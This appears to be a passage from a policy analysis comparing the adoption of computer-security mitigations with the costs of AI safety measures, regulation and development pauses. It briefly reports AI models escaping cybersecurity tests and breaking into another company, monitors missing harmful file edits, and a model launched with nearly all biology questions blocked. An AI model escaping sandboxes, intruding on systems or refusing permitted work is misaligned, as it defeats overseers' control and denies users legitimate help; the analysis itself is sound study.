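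OpenAI may have lost less ground to its main rival than the dates suggest, because Anthropic slowed down too. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs that summer and disclosed three in which Claude models had escaped. According to 北京商报, it then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. Both companies slowed down because of their own failures, so we can't infer from their pauses whether either would have stopped while the other carried on.

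### Costs promised in advance

OpenAI had made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it set up a team, co-led by Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power. Leike resigned the same month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

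The pledge was easy to put off because it set no amount for any particular year, nobody outside the company could check it, and no product depended on it. The Preparedness Framework instead set a level of ability and the steps required when a model reached it, and OpenAI did slow Astra down. Many developers have made similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

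Astra is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that such promises can work. OpenAI's models had broken into another company a month earlier, so OpenAI might have slowed down even without a framework. It also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, since its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group.

Protecting model weights is a harder case because keeping the promise could cost much more. Anyone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, as people already do with open-weight models. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish used a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 stops skilled criminal groups, and level 5 is meant to stop the most capable governments. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, guessed that most developers were between levels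 2 and 3.

Getting to level 5 might take five years of research and about a third of a company's budget. The budget figure is Ladish's guess, from a talk nearly three years old. If it is roughly right, a company that spends $2 billion on everything else would have to spend another $1 billion on security, and its total costs would be 50% higher than those of a rival that did the same work without the added security.

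Companies have a reason to protect their weights, which are very valuable. Ladish thinks this is enough to get them to level 3 and perhaps level 4. Beyond that, most of the benefit goes to the public, while the company pays for the security and falls behind its competitors. One careful company also can't solve the problem alone, because a thief can steal a similar model from a careless one. Ladish therefore expected governments would have to help.

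### State laws in the US

A law could remove the disadvantage of being careful by requiring every competitor to take the same precautions. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but these mainly require developers to disclose information.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

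New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold. It also requires a published framework, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

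The fines are small relative to revenue. The smallest company that New York's law covers has $500 million in annual revenue, so it takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A $1 million fine would hardly persuade a company to pause for two weeks, though the publicity might.

A bigger limitation is that each developer writes its own framework. Two rivals must both publish one, but the first can promise to stop training at a certain level of danger while the second promises only to consider stopping. California can then fine only the first for carrying on. The law makes promises more reliable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria to assess what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to, because new laws increasingly rely on these documents.

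OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It says the company will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that goes further than the law. The rule that slowed Astra comes from the Preparedness Framework, so it isn't clear that a state could have enforced it.

None of the three laws sets a minimum budget for security, as Hastings's FairShare scheme would. They may still help buyers judge how well they are protected. Incident reports show which developers have had failures, and an auditor can check claims that a customer can't.

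### Thirty days before release

The federal government can delay a release directly. An executive order from June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licence, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

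Two cases from that month support Lawfare's view. The government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. It also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). A company that has just seen a rival lose its best product for more than two weeks may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request.

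A fixed wait would treat competitors roughly equally. If one company has a model ready on June 1 and another on June 10, a 30-day wait moves their releases to July 1 and July 10, so the first keeps its nine-day lead. Approving customers one by one can take any length of time, so a company delayed longer than its rival could lose its lead. Companies also can't plan for rules they haven't seen, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

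### The European postponement

The European Union has postponed some of the binding duties in its AI Act. The postponed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and include requirements for risk management and human oversight. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of these uses and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

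The European Commission had argued that companies couldn't reasonably comply before the technical standards were ready. That is a fair point, since a company that guesses the standards wrong may have to redo the work. But the delay is hard on companies that prepared for the original date, because they have already paid to comply, while their slower competitors have another 12 to 16 months. If companies come to expect postponements, they have less reason to prepare for the next deadline. The people whose job and loan applications these systems assess also wait longer for protection.

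### Whether developers want to be bound

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for consistent transparency rules and government action that would "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capability. The argument is the one Ladish made about model weights, that a careful company acting alone falls behind its competitors and may not make the world much safer.

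OpenAI has a commercial interest in a law requiring offline training and monitoring, as Anthropic does in its shared rules on jailbreaks. OpenAI had already paid for both measures, and the law would impose similar costs on competitors that hadn't. This interest is a reason to look closely at who writes the requirements, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Developers also have reasons to keep control of the details. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that a developer should need structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, but that nobody can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A law that fixed today's methods might soon be out of date. OpenAI's argument for the safety of a training run failed in September because of one gap in DNS filtering. OpenAI has also said it will work on voluntary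 standards with other developers "with or without government support". This would be quicker than waiting for a law, but any company could leave when the standards became more burdensome.

President Trump objects to slowing down because of competition with China. Condon reports that after OpenAI's second pause, Trump told reporters the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", although he had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who could narrow the gap while American companies waited. But if the lead is as large as Trump says, a two-week pause would be less risky for the US than for a country that was level with its rivals.

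## What decided adoption, and how far it carries over to AI

OpenAI paused its training after its own models had broken into another company, and Linux's developers accepted a fix that caused a large slowdown after researchers had shown that any program could read the kernel's memory. Most safety measures had no such event to prompt them, and people adopted, weakened or ignored them for more ordinary reasons. Those reasons are easier to test by comparing all the cases.

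In this table the payer is whoever bears most of the cost, including engineers' time. The overheads come from different tests and machines, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Measure | Overhead | What broke | Payer | Decider | Default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 0–5% | Nothing | Computer owners | Compiler and system makers | On | Nearly universal outside embedded devices |
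| Non-executable memory | About 0% | Programs that generate code | Computer owners | System makers | On, but opt-in for desktop Windows programs | Nearly universal |
| DEP and ASLR in other companies' Windows programs | About 0% | Little | Program makers | Program makers | Off | Half of 16 programs had neither in 2010 |
| Position-independent programs, 32-bit | 10% | Nothing | Computer owners | Linux distributions | Off | A few exposed programs |
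| Position-independent programs, 64-bit | 2–4% | Nothing | Computer owners | Linux distributions | On | Common by 2017 |
| Strict control-flow integrity | Under 4% in Chrome | Separate libraries, mismatched types | Programmers | Program and system makers | Off | Chrome, part of Android, almost none of Debian |
| Control Flow Guard | No comparable figure | Little | Computer owners | Microsoft | On in Windows, off for other programs | About 97% of Windows files |
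| Page-table isolation and related fixes | Under 0.5% to over 30% | Nothing | Computer owners | Kernel developers | On for affected chips | Kept |
| STIBP for every program | Up to 50% | Nothing | Computer owners | Kernel developers | On, then off | Withdrawn within weeks |
| Turning off hyper-threading | No comparable figure | Nothing | Computer owners | Kernel developers | Off | A cautious minority |
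| Bounds checks at Google | 0.3% | Programs with hidden bugs | Google | Google | On | All its servers, with few exceptions |
| Memory tagging, Apple | About 2% | Other companies' apps left out | Apple and its customers | Apple | On for the system | Every iPhone 17 |
| Memory tagging, Pixel 8 | 8–56% | Some apps | Phone owners | Google | Off | People who choose it |
| Windows memory integrity | Varies | Old drivers | PC owners | Microsoft, then the user | On for many new PCs | Partial |
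| Standard mitigations in routers | 0–7% each | Little | Router makers | Router makers | Off | Mostly missing |
| User Account Control | Prompts in half of sessions | Programs that needed administrator rights | Users and program makers | Microsoft | On | Kept, but softened |
| **AI:** misuse classifiers | 24%, later about 1% | Some harmless requests, and most biology on Fable 5 | Anthropic, biologists, security staff | Anthropic | On | The 24% version apparently never shipped |
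| Approval prompts for agents | Users' time | Nothing | Users | Anthropic, then the user | On until August 2026 | Replaced by auto mode |
| Auto mode | Not published | 0.4% of harmless actions | Anthropic | Anthropic | On | Default for individuals and teams |
| CaMeL | 5–44 points fewer tasks | Steps nobody planned for | Users | Product makers | Off | Research |
| Safety training | 1–31 points in open models | Harmless requests | All users | Developers | On | Standard |
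| Readable reasoning | Extra computing or some lost ability | Nothing | Developers | Developers | Chosen in training | Kept so far, without a promise |
| OpenAI's pauses and new controls | About 25 days, and 20% for monitoring | Research jobs | OpenAI | OpenAI | Set off by failures | Pauses over, controls kept |

### Five explanations

Low overhead was the closest thing to a requirement for adoption. Of the 16 security measures, eight slowed programs by less than about 7%, and five of those became defaults. Four slowed programs by 10% or more on some tests, and of those, only page-table isolation stayed on for everyone with an affected processor. The other four have no comparable figure.

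Many low-overhead measures still failed to spread, including Fortify Source in routers and DEP and ASLR in third-party Windows programs. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert point out in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* that graphics processors, the main chips for machine learning, also still lack non-executable memory and read-only program code. Ordinary processors have had both for more than two decades. The lack of these protections on graphics processors also undermines control-flow integrity, which helps little if an attacker can rewrite the program.

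Compatibility problems explain why Debian barely used control-flow integrity, but they don't explain what happened to other mitigations. DEP shut down Word 2002 at startup for one user, yet it became nearly universal. User Account Control interrupted half of all sessions, and Microsoft kept it. Developers rejected position-independent programs on 32-bit machines and STIBP as defaults because both slowed programs down, though neither broke anything. Whether a mitigation breaks something seems to matter less than who has to fix it and whether they have a reason to. Software makers fixed the programs that caused prompts in Windows, but Debian's volunteers had little reason to rebuild programs that already worked.

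Google both decided to add bounds checks and benefited from them, which is a good explanation for why it adopted them. The lack of a decision-maker who also benefited helps explain what happened with the routers. But Dave Hansen, who worked on page-table isolation, said that the people who most needed it were often the keenest to turn it off. Google also left memory tagging off, though it could have gained much the same publicity from it as Apple did. In AI, Anthropic turned on classifiers that mostly protect people who aren't its customers.

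A demonstrated attack, Meltdown, led to the adoption of page-table isolation, which had been designed before anyone knew it would stop that attack. Elsewhere, attacks had much less effect on adoption. Jacobs and colleagues trace the exploitation of memory errors back to the Morris worm, which spread through a buffer overflow in 1988. OpenBSD, the first system to adopt ProPolice, turned its canaries on 14 years later. Linux leaves hyper-threading on although researchers have published the attacks that turning it off would prevent. Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Kernel Continues To Offer Mitigation for Spectre Mitigation* describes system administrators who disliked the Spectre fixes more than the flaws and asked for a way to disable them, which the kernel's developers provided.

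Linux administrators could turn off the processor mitigations, which may have made the slow default easier to accept. According to the kernel documentation, a single setting disables all of them. An administrator with an isolated machine could therefore avoid the slowdown without persuading the developers to remove the protection for everyone else.

The default differs from the other four explanations because somebody has to choose it. Once they have, it explains how far a measure spreads. Nearly all the relevant Windows files had canaries when the compiler added them automatically. But defaults don't always determine adoption. Programmers used Windows's pointer encoding in 77% of files although it took extra work, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the default prompts turned off.

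No single condition explains every case in the table, but two combinations of conditions explain most of them. A measure usually becomes a default if it slows ordinary work by no more than a few percent and whoever decides can turn it on without relying on outsiders who gain little from helping. People accept slowdowns of tens of percent if somebody has shown an attack that breaks a promise the product depends on, such as keeping one cloud customer's data from another, and no fix with a smaller slowdown is available. Even then, they look for ways to reduce the slowdown. User Account Control fits neither combination, and routers fit the first only if "outsiders" includes the chip makers whose old software kits the router vendors used.

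### Predictions for AI

That rule came from looking at the cases, so it is no surprise that it fits them. It is more useful as a source of predictions about AI that could turn out to be wrong:

1. No leading developer will run a safety measure that adds more than 10% to the computing power needed for answers, by default and on all traffic to a general-purpose product, for a full year.
2. If a measure makes customers change how they work, the developer will narrow it, replace it or make it optional within two years.
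3. A developer will accept a large cost only after a real attack or failure, and will cut that cost by at least half within three years. "Large" means more than 10% extra computing, more than a week's delay, or blocking a whole subject.
4. If most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers, a developer won't accept a loss that customers notice unless a government requires it.

The first prediction is close to Jan Leike's forecast about a 10% tax, but it has a time limit and a definition of the product. The three years in the third come from STIBP, whose compromise default lasted that long. Most of the AI decisions in the table had already happened, so these scores are a check on the rule and not a forecast that came true:

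| Prediction | Classifiers | Agents | Training and reasoning | Pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing above 10% | Held | No test | No test | No test |
| 2. Customers' work | Held | Held | No test | No test |
| 3. Large costs follow failures | Failed | No test | No test | Held so far |
| 4. Little for outsiders | Failed | No test | Mixed | Held |

Half of the 16 combinations can't be used to test the predictions. For example, how much computing auto mode uses isn't public, and OpenAI's 20% for monitoring applies to research rather than a product. Five predictions held. Anthropic apparently never shipped the classifiers with 24% computing overhead, though their refusals may have been the reason. It narrowed Fable 5's biology blocks within about two months and replaced the approval prompts in less than two years. OpenAI's pauses followed a break-in and an escape. OpenAI had earlier promised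 computing power for research on controlling future AI systems, which would mostly have helped people outside the company, and it largely didn't keep that promise.

Both failures involve the same decision. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, although nobody is known to have used its models for a biological attack, and customers noticed immediately. Training is a mixed case. Developers routinely teach models to refuse dangerous requests, which protects outsiders and annoys some users, but OpenAI has not promised to keep accepting the tradeoffs of readable reasoning.

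The security record therefore seems to be a fair guide to how much slowness and interruption a product can have, but it is a worse guide to what a company will do for outsiders. Anthropic had written down in advance which dangers would require stronger protection, and none of the software makers in the table had made a comparable promise about their mitigations.

The third prediction can also be tested in August 2029. It will have failed if OpenAI's monitoring still adds about 20% then and no law requires that much.

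### A hundredfold cost on one action in a thousand

The first prediction covers measures that apply to all traffic. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that people who expect the market to eliminate expensive safety measures usually assume that the measures must apply to every action. If a developer applies them only to the few actions that could lead to catastrophe, the average cost per action can be small.

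Suppose an especially safe system costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one and handles 0.1% of the work. Its blended overhead is

0.001 × (100 − 1) = 9.9%.

Gooen rounds this to 10%.

An overhead of 9.9% is still high by the standards of exploit mitigations. Linux distributions rejected position-independent programs on 32-bit machines over a slowdown of almost exactly that size. The overhead would fall to the 2–4% they later accepted only if the safe system handled just 0.02–0.04% of the work. But position-independent programs slowed everybody down, whereas the safer agent adds cost only to the few tasks that use it. A company that wants a critical database moved safely can pay for that agent without changing anyone else's price. Gooen expects that some customers would choose such an agent for their most important work even at 100 times the price.

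The harder problem is identifying the risky 0.1% of actions. Suppose an automatic check catches 90% of the risky actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It sends 0.09% + 1.00% = 1.09% of all actions to the expensive system, which raises the overhead to about 108%. Nearly all of that overhead comes from false alarms. To bring it back to 9.9%, the check could wrongly flag only one harmless action in 10,000, and it would still miss a tenth of the risky ones.

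Current checks fall on both sides of that line. Auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, which would mean an overhead of about 40% if each went to the expensive system. Anthropic's newest misuse classifiers refused 0.05% of traffic, which would mean about 5%, but those classifiers screen for forbidden subjects such as weapons. In the comments on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, one reader asked what the "top n% of tasks" was a percentage of, since developers already run classifiers on every prompt. The reply was that classifiers mainly refuse directly hazardous questions, while the post was about work such as changing a production database. That kind of work isn't forbidden, but it matters a great deal that the agent gets it right.

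The share of risky tasks also has to be measured by computing power, not by the number of actions. Gooen's examples include developing new AI models, which takes far more computing power than most tasks. If the risky 0.1% of tasks each use ten times as much computing power as the average harmless one, they account for about 1% of the total, and multiplying their use by 100 roughly doubles that total.

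Gooen also suggests that a company arrange its work so that only a few agents can do anything dangerous, just as only a few employees can use its bank account and everyone else has to send a request. The expensive system then handles whatever needs that access, which removes most of the need to guess whether each action is dangerous. Linux developers did something similar when they limited STIBP to sandboxed programs, but they later decided that even this slowed programs too much for the protection it gave.

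Either approach fails if the danger is somewhere unexpected. Gooen concedes that risk might be spread too widely to isolate, though he doubts it. The July break-in at OpenAI is a reason to take that possibility more seriously than he does. Beforehand, few people would have ranked writing files to an internal service among the riskiest 0.1% of actions. In the independent test of auto mode, many of the harmful changes were ordinary file edits, which never reached the classifier.

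### Ten percent, counted in days

Some people think developers can afford safety costs because AI is improving so quickly. A 10% cost, on this view, only means arriving a little later. If the available computing power multiplies by g each year, a developer that needs a fraction c more of it for the same result is behind by

days = 365 × ln(1 + c) / ln(g).

With a 10% overhead and computing power that triples each year, the delay is about 32 days. If computing power doubles every two years, as it roughly did for ordinary computers, the delay is about 100 days.

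The current growth rate depends on whether one counts computing alone or also better software and data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. Better software and data also reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in "effective compute". In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's best guess is that the software part improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several lower estimates, around three or four times a year.

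| What grows | Growth per year | Delay from a 10% cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computing, doubling every two years | 1.4× | 100 days |
| New AI chip capacity | 2.5× | 38 days |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× | 32 days |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6× | 23 days |
| Computing used in training | 5× | 22 days |
| Effective compute, best guess | 50× | 9 days |

The growth figures for agent capacity and OpenAI's spending come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). Given the range for software progress, the last delay could be anywhere from 6 to 15 days. Even that range may be too narrow, because some of the measured software progress might come from training larger models, and multiplying the two rates would then count it twice.

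A permanent 10% cost on training therefore puts a developer about as far behind as OpenAI's two pauses, which together lasted about 25 days. The gap stays the same as long as the cost remains 10% and the developer can raise as much money as its rivals. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes one way the gap could widen. If developers use each generation of AI to do the safety work on the next, and the cost grows with each generation, the costs can compound.

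Three weeks is a short delay compared with the gap between the leading closed models and the best open-weight one, which Epoch AI estimated in October at six or seven months for cyberattack skills. A leading developer could accept the 10% penalty and stay well ahead of open-weight developers, though perhaps not ahead of its closest rival.

But the calculation doesn't show that developers will accept the overhead. Makers of ordinary software could also have reasoned that faster processors would make up for a 10% slowdown in about 100 days, yet they refused such slowdowns year after year. Their customers compared two products on the same day and the same processor. Faster hardware helped both, so the slower product was still 10% slower. Similarly, customers comparing two AI models whose prices differ by 10% still see that difference, however few days of progress it represents.

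*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes a mathematical model, developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. When the competitors are identical, cheaper computing makes them safer only if extra spending on both raises safety faster than performance. If more capable systems are much harder to make safe, cheaper computing reduces safety.

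Days of delay are the right unit for a safety measure's burden when being first matters more than price. For example, a laboratory that expects its next model to speed up its own research might not mind a safety measure that makes answers expensive to generate, but would object strongly to a month's review before each release.

### When the cost changes with ability

Both calculations assume a fixed cost, but a safety measure that is enough for today's models may not be enough for later ones. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes the safety investment a technology requires as a function of its capability. For some problems, the required investment levels off once someone finds a solution. Fire-resistant materials, for example, also work in taller buildings, and using them adds little to the total investment. Other problems need more work for as long as the technology advances.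 Cotton-Barratt's example of the second kind is computer security, because new infrastructure keeps giving attackers new ways in. Many real problems are a mixture of the two, as when a particular software flaw has a clean fix but new flaws keep appearing.

Cotton-Barratt expects the required share to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level, because some of the early spending is on research that only has to be done once. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether people can agree to pay. They should manage fairly easily if the share never exceeds 0.1%, but briefly spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination. Sudden peaks are harder to prepare for, and short ones are easier to get people to pay for. He guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are somewhat more capable than people.

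The overhead of the default processor fixes, position-independent programs and Anthropic's classifiers fell greatly over time. In each case, engineers or new hardware reduced the overhead while the task stayed much the same. Models that people struggle to evaluate may need different safety methods, whose overhead could start high again.

Cotton-Barratt's curve also answers a different question from the adoption record. It describes how much safety a technology needs, whereas the record describes how much people will pay. He draws lines for different levels of risk, so that if one knows what the world will spend, one can read off the danger that remains. Suppose companies will accept 3% and the technology needs 30%. The security record would then have predicted their behaviour correctly, and the outcome would still be a disaster. (His percentages compare total investment in safety with total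 investment in capability, including research, so they aren't the same as a program's slowdown.)

### Earlier lessons from security

Other writers have compared AI safety to computer security, mostly to ask whether defences will work. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* argues that developers patch each jailbreak as it appears but leave models open to similar ones, much as software makers patch individual attacks. It recommends designing models for security from the start.

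FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) addresses performance loss more directly. It describes a "robustness tax", the accuracy that a model loses when researchers make it harder to fool. In 2022, the best method with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to an image classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, a level unprotected models had reached in 2018. That is a lag of about four years, far longer than a delay of 22 days. FAR.AI also notes that software security has improved so much that few attackers can find a way to take over a major operating system remotely, while machine-learning systems are often still alarmingly easy to attack. Low-overhead mitigations probably contributed to that improvement, and there may be no equivalent for models with overhead as low.

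*Security Mindset* draws on more than 20 years of professional experience attacking and defending companies' software. In that experience, the best predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was how strongly its leaders supported security, and especially what they rewarded. One company threatened to fire any developer who marked a defect as closed without fixing it. Others tied leaders' bonuses to low defect rates and quick repairs.

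None of the five explanations includes the leaders' priorities, and perhaps one should. Those priorities might explain why OpenBSD, under Theo de Raadt, adopted canaries before far larger projects did, and why Anthropic accepted refusals that the rule didn't predict. But they are hard to measure in advance. An observer who infers how much a company's leaders care about safety from what they give up for it can't then use that to predict what they will give up.

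### Where the comparison could fail

Sixteen security measures are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because the same few companies appear repeatedly. The list also favours measures that somebody wrote about and leaves out most proposals that nobody built. Some rejections rested on bad estimates, as with bounds checks.

The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single case, where most other things stayed the same. Position-independent programs became a default after their slowdown fell, which supports a role for overhead. Comparing page-table isolation before and after Meltdown supports a role for attacks. Two versions of one Microsoft compiler had different defaults and very different results, so defaults seem to matter too. GrapheneOS turned on memory tagging on the same phones where Google left it off, which suggests that the decider's priorities also matter. There is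 only one good comparison for each factor, so any of them could mislead.

Another objection, from *The case for a negative alignment tax*, is that AI safety often improves the product. Google's bounds checks and auto mode both did, and measures like these should spread quickly. But they are weak evidence about the adoption of measures that don't improve the product for most users, such as a filter for questions about dangerous viruses.

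The harms are also different. Software makers could see attackers using buffer overflows, whereas many of the worst dangers from AI haven't happened. AI developers may therefore be willing to give up less for safety, although *Security Mindset* suggests that seeing the harm may not help as much as one would hope. The retailer TJX had one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, yet its share price soon recovered. Customers and other victims bear much of the damage from such breaches. *Security Mindset* also raises the concern that developers of very capable AI won't get the many real examples that software engineers needed before they understood some flaws properly.

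On the other hand, Anthropic turned on its classifiers when it couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous. Most software makers did less about flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Tests of a model's abilities may partly take the place of a demonstrated attack, but they are weaker evidence because a company can dispute what a test means more easily than a break-in.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, while thousands write software, so AI companies should find it easier to agree on a common standard. The table gives this some support, since Apple and Google, deciding for products they controlled, managed changes that Debian's scattered volunteers didn't. But a small number of competitors isn't enough if they are evenly matched. In the model by Trager, Emery-Xu and their co-author, safety tends to be highest when one developer is so far ahead that it has little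 to fear. It is lower when competitors are level, and it can be especially low when the leader is only slightly ahead, because those behind may give up safety to catch up. Helping the more careful company doesn't always make AI safer either, since its rivals may take more risks in response. The summary suggests tying any subsidy to good behaviour, such as passing a safety audit.

The most serious difference is who is protected. Refusing to help with a biological weapon protects strangers, and the person who made the request gains nothing. Security has few cases like this, and they aren't encouraging. Most router makers didn't add low-overhead protections even though hacked routers harm other people, and Google didn't turn on memory tagging by default despite its benefit to owners of other phones.

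Anthropic's classifiers show that it would be too pessimistic to predict from those cases that AI developers will do almost nothing for outsiders. But using the classifiers was one company's decision, made under a policy it can change.
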